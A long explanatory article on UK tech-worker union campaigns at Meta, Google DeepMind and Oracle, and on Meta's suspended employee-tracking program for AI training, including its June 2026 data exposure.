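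The layoffs also contributed to the union drive. A London employee who helped start the campaign told Bansal that most colleagues had until recently seen no need to organize, because they thought high pay made up for the risk of losing their jobs. They then faced what the employee called "invasive monitoring" and "absolute disrespect", as well as work on training AI models. The employee decided to organize rather than quit, took the display name "Union Rep" on internal platforms and contacted every union available before starting to work with UTAW.

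The campaign recruited members through a website, Leanin.uk. The Jerusalem Post says the name refers to the book by Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer, which encouraged women to seek equal footing at work. In a statement to Reuters, Payne accused management of "reckless and expensive bets" and said staff faced job cuts, "draconian surveillance" and having to train the "inefficient systems" that were supposed to replace them. The surveillance was in the United States, so she was speaking for Meta's workers in general.

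Payne wouldn't tell WIRED how many employees wanted a union, but called the number "significant" and unprecedented. In June the London employee reported "a good number of sign ups" and hoped to go "from hundreds to thousands". That suggests at least a few hundred people had joined, but organizers have good reason to sound optimistic, and no one outside the campaign has confirmed a figure.

### How a British union wins recognition

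Recognition means that an employer negotiates with a union on behalf of a group of workers, called the bargaining unit. An employer can agree to this voluntarily. If it refuses, the union can turn to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal. The official guide, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the procedure for England, Scotland and Wales:

1. The union sends the employer a written request that identifies the bargaining unit. The employer has 10 working days to respond.
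2. If the employer declines but offers to negotiate, the two sides have another 20 working days, which they can agree to extend. The public conciliation service, Acas, can help them.
3. If the employer refuses or the talks fail, the union can apply to the CAC. At least 10 percent of the workers in the bargaining unit must belong to the union. The CAC has 10 working days to decide whether to accept the application.
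4. If the two sides disagree about who belongs in the bargaining unit, they have 20 working days to settle it. After that the CAC has 10 working days to decide.
5. If more than half the workers in the unit are union members, the CAC can recognize the union without a ballot. If it calls a ballot, the union needs a majority of the votes cast.

These steps add up to as much as 70 working days, or 14 weeks, before any ballot, and the CAC can extend most of the deadlines. UTAW's campaign at the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, has taken longer. The union asked for recognition on 24 June 2026, when a substantial majority of the foundation's British staff were already members, according to UTAW's *UK Wikipedia Workers seek union recognition* (2026). But the company that formally employs them wanted to exclude managers, lawyers and human resources staff from the bargaining unit, the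 group the union would represent. According to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide who belongs in the unit by 20 November, nearly five months after the request.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made union recognition easier to win. Previously, a union had to show the CAC that most workers in the unit were likely to support it, for example with a petition. It also needed yes votes from at least 40 percent of everyone in the unit, so staff who didn't vote counted against it. Both requirements ended on 6 April 2026, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026).

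Payne told WIRED that the new laws had made Meta's employees more hopeful. In *Trade Union Roundtable* (Midgley, Sharp and colleagues, 2026), a UTAW organizer at Google's AI research lab, DeepMind, expected the laws to "dramatically shorten the path to formal recognition". The organizer also welcomed a lower membership threshold, but the government hasn't introduced one yet. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the act lets ministers set the threshold between 2 and 10 percent, but it stays at 10 until they make new regulations. The official guide for applications from 30 October still gives 10 percent.

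### Would 500 members be enough?

The London employee told Bansal that the campaign needed only 500 sign-ups for Meta to have a recognized union. *Prospect union strikes deal with Meta to open up access* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Meta had about 5,000 staff in the UK, so 500 would be 10 percent. If those 500 were union members, not just people who signed up on a website, that would be enough to apply to the CAC for recognition but not to guarantee it.

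The table assumes a bargaining unit of exactly 5,000 people.

| Stage | Before 6 April 2026 | Since 6 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applying to the CAC | 500 members, plus evidence of likely majority support | 500 members |
| Recognition without a ballot | 2,501 members | 2,501 members |
| Winning if 1,500 people vote | Impossible, because the union needs 2,000 yes votes | 751 yes votes |
| Winning if 4,000 people vote | 2,001 yes votes | 2,001 yes votes |

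If only the 500 members voted yes, the union would need fewer than 500 no votes to win. That would require turnout below 20 percent, which is unlikely in a contested ballot, so the organizers would need votes from many people who hadn't joined. Still, the employee's claim was closer to the truth than it would have been a year earlier, because 500 members can now get the union to a ballot without evidence of wider support.

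UTAW could lower the number of members it needs by proposing a smaller unit. For a unit of 2,000 engineers in London, for example, it would need 200 members to apply. Meta could object, and the CAC would have to consider first whether the unit was compatible with effective management. The CAC also tries to avoid splitting a workforce into many small units. If it chose a larger unit, the union would have to meet the 10 percent test again.

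Applying with the bare minimum is risky because once the CAC accepts a union's application, that union can't apply again for substantially the same unit for three years, even if it withdraws. Recruiting thousands, as the London employee hoped to do, was therefore a better plan than stopping at 500.

British employees can also join the union more discreetly than Americans could sign the petition. The CAC checks membership by comparing the union's list with the employer's, and it keeps both confidential. Meta would learn how many of its staff had joined, but not their names.

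### What recognition would cover

A union that wins recognition through the CAC gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over software that records employees. UTAW could therefore win a ballot and still have no right to negotiate over MCI. American unions are better off in this respect, since *Colgate-Palmolive* treats hidden cameras as a subject for bargaining. A British bargaining unit also wouldn't include the US employees whom Meta was recording.

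Meta could agree to discuss more than the law requires, including a promise not to bring the software to Britain. Recognition would help more directly with layoffs. An employer that plans to make 20 or more people redundant at one site within 90 days must consult any union recognized for those workers, though it doesn't need the union's consent.

### A rival union at Meta

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that UTAW has asked Meta for recognition, and no membership figure more recent than the vague ones from June. When UTAW asked the Wikimedia Foundation for recognition, it announced the request the same day, so it might well have publicized a request to Meta. But it could also be recruiting quietly or talking to Meta in private.

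In the latest public development, Meta agreed in September to let another union, Prospect, speak to its UK staff and recruit members. A Meta spokesperson told Kelly that employees who wanted to learn about membership now had "a straightforward way to do so". Prospect already had some members among the UK staff. When Meta announced cuts of about 5 percent of its global workforce in January 2025, the union promised in *Further job cuts at Meta concerning for workers and UK tech sector* (2025) to represent its members' interests.

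Meta signed the agreement shortly before October, when unions gained a legal right of access to workplaces. In November, Google agreed to let Prospect recruit in its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). The new right probably influenced both decisions. The DeepMind organizer predicted that securing access could take up to a year in some cases, and would have preferred to be able to email every employee. The organizer also dismissed the £75,000 maximum fine for employers that don't comply as "a rounding error" for a large technology company.

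Access for Prospect could make recognition harder for UTAW. If each union had the required 10 percent and they submitted competing applications for overlapping units, the CAC would have to reject both. UTAW generally couldn't apply if Meta already recognized Prospect for even one worker in UTAW's proposed unit. The unions could avoid a clash by applying together. Nothing suggests that Meta made the agreement to hinder UTAW.

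### Google DeepMind and the Oracle letter

CWU and another union, Unite, have made a joint application for staff at DeepMind's London office. That campaign became public in early May. Computer Weekly reported that 98 percent of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted supported seeking recognition. Many reports described this as a vote by the employees to unionize. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize", which is accurate if "vote" means a ballot of all the staff concerned.

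The DeepMind employees object to military uses of their work. They want an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that Google rejected voluntary recognition in May but offered to negotiate through Acas. When those talks produced no agreement, the unions applied to the CAC on 12 November. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, quotes a CWU official who accused management of treating the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith.

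Steinhorn (2026) interviewed DeepMind employees for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, published on 1 December. They were expecting a ballot soon, and she put the bargaining unit at 1,200 people. They told her that, according to DeepMind, employees could bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which projects they work on. The company is right about what the law guarantees, except that it also covers pay. The union would have to persuade Google to go beyond that legal minimum to win a say over military contracts.

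The laid-off Oracle workers had no union to negotiate for them. With help from What We Will, an organizing group for tech workers, people from several countries drafted their letter in a Slack channel that grew to hundreds of members. They asked for higher severance pay and longer healthcare coverage. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters, so they sent those too, and according to Bansal nothing happened. One organizer said they submitted requests through a ticketing portal and got unexplained replies from anonymous human resources staff. Because they had already lost their jobs, they couldn't pressure Oracle by stopping work.

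| Campaign | Main concern | Route | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's UK staff | Tracking, job cuts and training AI | Recruiting members for UTAW | No public recognition request |
| Google DeepMind's UK staff | Military uses of AI | Application to the CAC by CWU and Unite | Ballot expected as of 1 December |
| Laid-off Oracle workers | Severance pay and healthcare | A joint letter, then individual ones | No concessions as of June |

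### Earlier organizing by tech workers

According to Emily Mazo, the Columbia researcher, tech workers shifted around 2019 from protesting over issues such as government contracts and discrimination to organizing over working conditions. From then until 2022, they shared salary information, demanded that employers reinstate fired colleagues and formed unions. In 2019 workers at HCL Technologies in Pittsburgh formed the first recognized majority union of software engineers in the United States.

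Mazo told Bansal that the current wave differs because tech workers feel much less secure. Companies have been laying people off since late 2022, and AI developers' promises to automate programming have given employers a new justification. This fits the London employee's account of why colleagues at Meta changed their minds. It also fits the account of Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and member of the Alphabet Workers Union, who told Bansal that conversations about organizing had doubled in a year and that his union was asking Google to offer voluntary exit packages before forcing anyone out.

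DeepMind is a poorer fit. Its employees are protesting over military contracts, much as tech workers did before 2019, though now through a union. According to Steinhorn, the lab hasn't laid anyone off in years and worries about losing researchers it can't easily replace. People in that position can risk making demands about what their work is used for. Meta, by contrast, had just cut a tenth of its workforce, and the London organizer would speak to Bansal only anonymously.

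## June to December 2026: pauses, a data exposure and suspension

On 2 June 2026, six weeks after announcing MCI, Meta told US employees that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. On 22 June it suspended the whole program, hours after staff learned that anyone at the company could open data MCI had collected. The protest largely explains the pauses but is a weaker explanation for the suspension, though it may have affected how long the suspension lasted.

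### The June memo

Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta Superintelligence Labs, announced the pauses in a memo to staff. He wrote that Meta remained confident in its privacy protections but had heard employees' concerns about personal data, battery life and "wanting more control over when capturing happens", according to *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026). His team had also reduced the software's battery use.

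Employees could pause recording for tasks such as scheduling a personal appointment. Recording resumed automatically after 30 minutes, according to heise online's *After protests*, so someone who spent 45 minutes on a benefits form had to remember to pause it again. Reports on the memo mention no daily limit on pauses, and sixteen would have covered an eight-hour day.

Some employees could also request a full exemption. Engadget's *Meta will reportedly let employees take 30-minute breaks from its tracking program*, which cites The Information, lists three eligible groups: people who dealt with sensitive material, remote workers with bandwidth concerns, and people who often worked where they couldn't keep a laptop plugged in. The list does not include employees who simply disliked being recorded.

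According to heise online, Meta was expanding existing exemptions. If so, some people were exempt from MCI before June, despite Bosworth's statement that nobody could opt out on a work laptop. This slightly supports the petition's allegation about executives, but heise online doesn't identify who was exempt.

The memo also promised that MCI would summarize employees' activities instead of recording the exact words they typed, and that only a few engineers could open the raw data. Summaries would fix part of the problem with typed text, since a note that someone "wrote to her manager" can't teach a model the wording of her message about an illness. But the note can't teach it what to type either, so Meta might have needed the exact words for some tasks. If the software made the summaries on the laptop, the original words never had to reach Meta's servers.

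The table compares the June changes with the petition.

| Petition's demand or complaint | What Meta offered | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Meta should not collect computer-use data for AI training | Pauses of up to 30 minutes | Recording restarted automatically |
| Employees had not consented | Exemptions for three groups | Nobody could get an exemption just by objecting |
| Protections for sensitive data were vague | Summaries, and raw data for only a few engineers | Employees couldn't check either promise |
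| Nobody had produced a completed privacy review | A statement that MCI had passed several layers of risk review | Employees still wanted the review itself |
| Executives could allegedly opt out | No reported answer | The allegation was still unresolved |

Meta had therefore met no part of the petition's central demand, and the organizers replied that it should scrap the program. One employee quoted in the BBC's *Meta halts worker tracking for AI training due to privacy fears* called the pauses "just an attempt at damage control".

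The pause button helped somewhat, because an employee could now book a doctor's appointment without Meta recording it. But it worked only for private business that the employee could anticipate. A colleague's message about a divorce could appear on the screen at any moment, and the colleague had no way to pause the recording.

### The exposure

Kasriel later told staff that Meta had discovered the exposure on Thursday 18 June and addressed it within four hours. Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* that the fix didn't hold and the company had to restrict access further.

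Most employees seem to have heard about it the following Monday, when an engineer issued an internal security notice. Paul and Singh, who reviewed internal documents for Reuters, write that an employee had filed a "SEV", Meta's name for a high-priority incident report. That employee may have been the same engineer, but no one has said who first noticed the problem on 18 June. Rollet and Dixit (2026) report in *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* that the incident was rated SEV 2, on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5.

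Meta has also not said when the data became accessible. It could have been accessible for at most about two months, from the start of the program to 22 June. The company had marked the incident as closed by the end of that day, which WIRED took to mean that Meta had probably solved the problem.

The notice described "employee data across 45,000 hive tables". Hive, originally developed by engineers at Facebook, is software for storing and searching very large collections of records. A Hive table has rows and columns, like a spreadsheet, but can hold billions of rows. In a table of mouse clicks, each row might be one click, with columns for the time, the app and the position on the screen. Someone with access can write a short query to find, for example, every click in Gmail on 4 May.

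The number of tables is a poor guide to the amount of data, because a table can be tiny or enormous and needn't correspond to one employee or one recording. Software that created one table a day for each of 200 apps would make about 12,000 in two months, and researchers often save extra copies as they work. Still, 45,000 open tables are a much bigger problem than a single misplaced file.

The internal documents listed four categories of data, without defining them.

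| Category | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| "Full prompts and transcriptions" | Requests that employees typed to AI tools, and text versions of speech or other recordings |
| "Private conversations" | Emails, chats or direct messages |
| "People & performance data" | Personnel information, perhaps including performance reviews |
| "DSS sensitivity ratings (1-4)" | Labels showing how sensitive a piece of data is |

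Because the tables contained performance data, an employee might have been able to read what a manager thought of a colleague. The data doesn't show that Meta had broken its promise not to assess employees with MCI, because a manager could have put it there by writing a review in an approved app, without anyone planning to use it.

The full prompts are harder to reconcile with the June memo because they are not summaries. MCI may have recorded them before Kasriel's team made the change, in which case Meta had protected new recordings better but left old ones as they were.

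If the sensitivity ratings were attached to individual records, they could have made the exposure worse by letting someone looking for secrets go straight to the records rated most sensitive.

One employee pointed out in response to the incident report that "many thousands of employees" had opened personal tax and medical information on their work computers. Some later articles made this sound like part of the leak. The employee's comment is good evidence of what MCI might have recorded, but Ticong notes that nobody has confirmed that the exposed tables contained tax or medical records.

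### How the access controls failed

Bosworth told employees on 22 June that Meta had "misconfigured ACLs". An access control list (ACL) is a list of the people and groups allowed to open or change something, such as a data table, and the system should refuse anyone else. For MCI's raw data, the list should have contained only the few engineers Kasriel had mentioned.

Bosworth gave more detail in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, which Thompson filmed in late June and released in July. He said the original data was "quite secure", but a researcher working with it had "put it in a place it wasn't supposed to go", according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. By then the data was in a "transformed state".

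The two explanations are compatible. Suppose five engineers can open a table of recordings, and one of them runs a program that divides the recordings into tasks and saves the results in a shared workspace. Access to the original table is still limited to those five, but every employee can read the copy because it has the workspace's permissions. Meta could prevent this by making every copy inherit the original's restrictions, so that a researcher would need permission to loosen them.

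Bosworth's account suggests that one person's mistake caused the exposure. That may be true, but a company that stores its employees' private conversations should expect researchers to make copies and should design its controls accordingly. He was more candid in June, when he admitted that the program had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. The word "transformed" isn't very reassuring either, since the documents still listed full prompts and private conversations.

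An employee's analysis in May had found that Meta wasn't encrypting the data, but encryption might not have helped. A data warehouse with ordinary encryption automatically decrypts a table for anyone on the table's access list, which in this case included everyone. Meta would have needed to encrypt the data with a separate key that only a few people held.

In the spring Bosworth had assured employees that MCI was "tightly controlled" and had the same protections as Meta's other sensitive datasets. If that was true, those datasets may have been at risk too. The company had other recent failures, including a flaw in its AI chatbot that let people take over several Instagram accounts in May, Rollet and Dixit write. Meta had also begun using AI for some of its reviews of products' privacy and security risks. WIRED couldn't establish whether AI had any part in the MCI failure.

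### Who opened the data

After the May layoffs Meta had about 70,000 employees, all of whom could in principle open the tables. A marketing employee who had never queried the warehouse was unlikely to find them by chance, but engineers and data scientists, who search such tables for work, could have found them much more easily.

It is less clear how many people opened the data. Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesman, said the company had "no indication at this time that any data was improperly accessed by Meta employees". He did not say that nobody had opened it. At least one person had presumably looked closely enough to report the problem, and others may have opened a table by accident or for legitimate work.

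Clayton's statement is also limited as evidence, because he made it on the same day that Bosworth wrote that Meta still had to "track down every data access and understand it". A company that has just begun checking its logs will often have no indication of misuse, whether or not there was any. An employee who was furious about the exposure had also seen no "evidence of malicious access", but may not have had the logs.

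Data warehouses normally record who ran each query and when, so Meta could probably settle the question if it has logs for the whole time the tables were open. Bosworth promised to share the findings with staff, and in July The Next Web reported that the investigation was continuing.

There is no evidence that any recordings left the company. Reporters obtained screenshots and documents about the incident, which describe the data but do not include it. Bosworth told Thompson that there had been "no breach" and that Meta did not suspect foul play.

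If he meant that no outsider had broken in, nothing published contradicts him. But privacy law often defines "breach" more broadly. Under the GDPR, it can include unauthorized access by a company's own staff, and MCI could record messages from European employees. The logs also matter because an employee with access could have copied a table to a personal device.

### What the petition had predicted

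The petition had warned about "the potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure", and some employees thought the exposure had proved them right. They were right on the main point, because Meta had failed to keep sensitive data from the rest of its staff.

The organizers' more specific prediction, about Social Security numbers and health information, is still unconfirmed. No report has identified an employee harmed by the exposure, and the leak to outsiders feared in the petition hasn't happened as far as anyone knows.

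MCI lasted two months, while thousands of employees watched it closely and executives had strong reason to be careful. Meta could argue that it found and fixed the mistake, and that a single mistake doesn't make the whole idea unsafe, but this would be more persuasive if the program had run for years.

### The suspension

On the morning of 22 June, Meta did not appear to have decided to stop the program. Clayton at first confirmed to WIRED only that the company was investigating. Employees then posted many critical comments on internal forums, asking how the privacy reviews had missed the problem and whether everyone affected could attend the meeting about it. As WIRED was publishing its story, Clayton added that Meta was pausing the program indefinitely, which the company had not yet told its employees.

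A source told Paul and Singh that the software was still recording that afternoon. Meta said it would take time to stop it for everyone. Kasriel wrote that the company would bring MCI back only when it was "confident in the effectiveness of our data protection controls", and he set no date.

MCI was still off two months later, according to Business Insider reporting that Business Standard summarized on 15 September. Meta said the program was suspended, not permanently cancelled, and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Optional participation would be a much larger concession than the pauses, since employees could refuse without giving a reason, but it would not satisfy the petition, which opposed even voluntary recording.

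The program's status after mid-September is less certain. There is no confirmed report that Meta tested MCI again that autumn, though it could have done so with a few volunteers without announcing it.

The same September summary mentions no lawsuit or government investigation over the exposure. The 26 workers who sued Meta in July were challenging the layoffs. The Federal Trade Commission has some reason to take an interest, because its settlement with Meta requires the company, until 2040, to maintain processes for avoiding breaches. Current and former employees have told WIRED that these requirements are outdated and inadequate.

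Suspending MCI didn't erase the existing recordings, and Bosworth didn't tell Thompson what would happen to them. Meta had earlier said that it couldn't find one person's data to delete it, but that wouldn't prevent it from deleting everyone's. Finding every copy that researchers had made would be harder, as the exposure showed. Meta may also have had good reason to keep the data for a while, because investigators needed to know what the open tables contained. Even deleting all the data wouldn't remove what any model had already learned from it.

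### Whether Meta trained AI on the recordings

Meta has not disclosed how it used MCI data or whether it trained a model on any of it, Business Standard reported in September.

Zuckerberg had come closest to an answer in the spring. In leaked audio quoted by Engadget, he told staff that Meta was using the data "to feed a very large amount of content into the AI model". This could mean that training had begun or that Meta planned to do it, because he went on to say that it would be a big advantage "if we can do it". He also said that Meta would probably do more projects like MCI if it worked.

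Bosworth's explanation of the exposure is better evidence that somebody was working with the recordings. A researcher had transformed them, probably to prepare them for training or a test. Bosworth also told Thompson that the program had gathered too much of the same thing, and that repeated examples were "collapsed into one". Meta's researchers had evidently learned something about how useful the data was, perhaps by removing duplicates or training small experimental models.

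*Meta Stops Employee Tracking Program Over Security Concerns* (Ramirez, 2026) adds that Kasriel told employees Meta already had enough data to evaluate the program's long-term value. Ramirez doesn't quote him, and Ticong, who covered other parts of his message, doesn't mention this. If the account is accurate, Meta regarded the first two months partly as a trial.

Meta therefore probably used some of the recordings in experiments. It is much less clear whether they helped train a publicly available model. Employees had expected the Applied AI team to use the recordings, which could have reached the model Meta released in July through that team. But the team produced plenty of other training material, and Meta hasn't credited MCI with contributing to the model.

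### Why Meta changed course

Employees had been protesting for six weeks when Meta introduced the pauses, and Kasriel explained the change by listing their complaints. The protest probably led to the changes, since the details of his memo closely match the complaints, from battery life to personal data, and Meta had little apparent reason to offer these particular changes otherwise. Kasriel did have some reason to flatter employees by suggesting that the company listened to them.

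A few weeks later, Bosworth gave Thompson a different reason for expanding the opt-outs, saying that variety in the data is "far more important than a high volume of the same thing". If 5,000 employees choose an option from the same menu, a model learns little more from recordings of all 5,000 than from recordings of 100, so Meta could let many of them stop recording without losing much.

Bosworth's explanation accounts for why Meta could allow the pauses, but it is less convincing as the reason Meta offered them. A company that needed more variety would seek out people with unusual jobs, but the June exemptions excused people who handled sensitive material, whose work was probably less repetitive than most. Bosworth also said the change came "a couple of weeks" after the launch, but it came six weeks after the announcement. Kasriel's memo is more reliable because it was written at the time.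 If Bosworth was right about variety, though, Meta had never needed to record nearly everyone.

The exposure was the immediate cause of the suspension. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company* (Washenko, 2026) attributes the decision to the leak rather than to employees' unhappiness with MCI. The dates support this, since Meta kept the program going through two months of protest and stopped it on the day the exposure became public.

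However, the exposure alone doesn't explain the timing of the pause. By Kasriel's account, Meta had known about it since 18 June, and it kept recording for four more days. By Monday, the company had learned that its first fix had failed, which was a good reason to stop, but employees and reporters had also found out about the exposure. Clayton announced the pause that day only after the criticism had begun, which suggests that the reaction mattered.

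The protest probably made that reaction stronger. Employees who had spent weeks asking about access controls immediately understood what the security notice meant, and reporters were already following the story. Meta's managers were also trying to repair relations with staff, and Bosworth had apologized the week before for the company's "atrocious" communication about its AI reorganization. If employees had accepted MCI without complaint, Meta might have fixed the tables and carried on.

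Meta marked the incident as closed on 22 June, yet MCI was still off at least two months later, so the length of the suspension needs another explanation. The investigation may have been slow, or the company may have struggled to build controls it trusted. It may also have concluded that more recordings weren't worth another dispute, particularly if it already had enough data to judge the program and much of that data was repetitive.

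Meta's promise to make participation optional is the best sign that the protest had a lasting effect. The security failure gave Meta no particular reason to drop the requirement, because volunteers' data would need better access controls just as much. Bosworth's point about variety might have made the change easier, but employees had been demanding consent since April. One told the BBC that many technical staff were open to helping Meta improve its AI, and were angry because the tracking "was forced on us".
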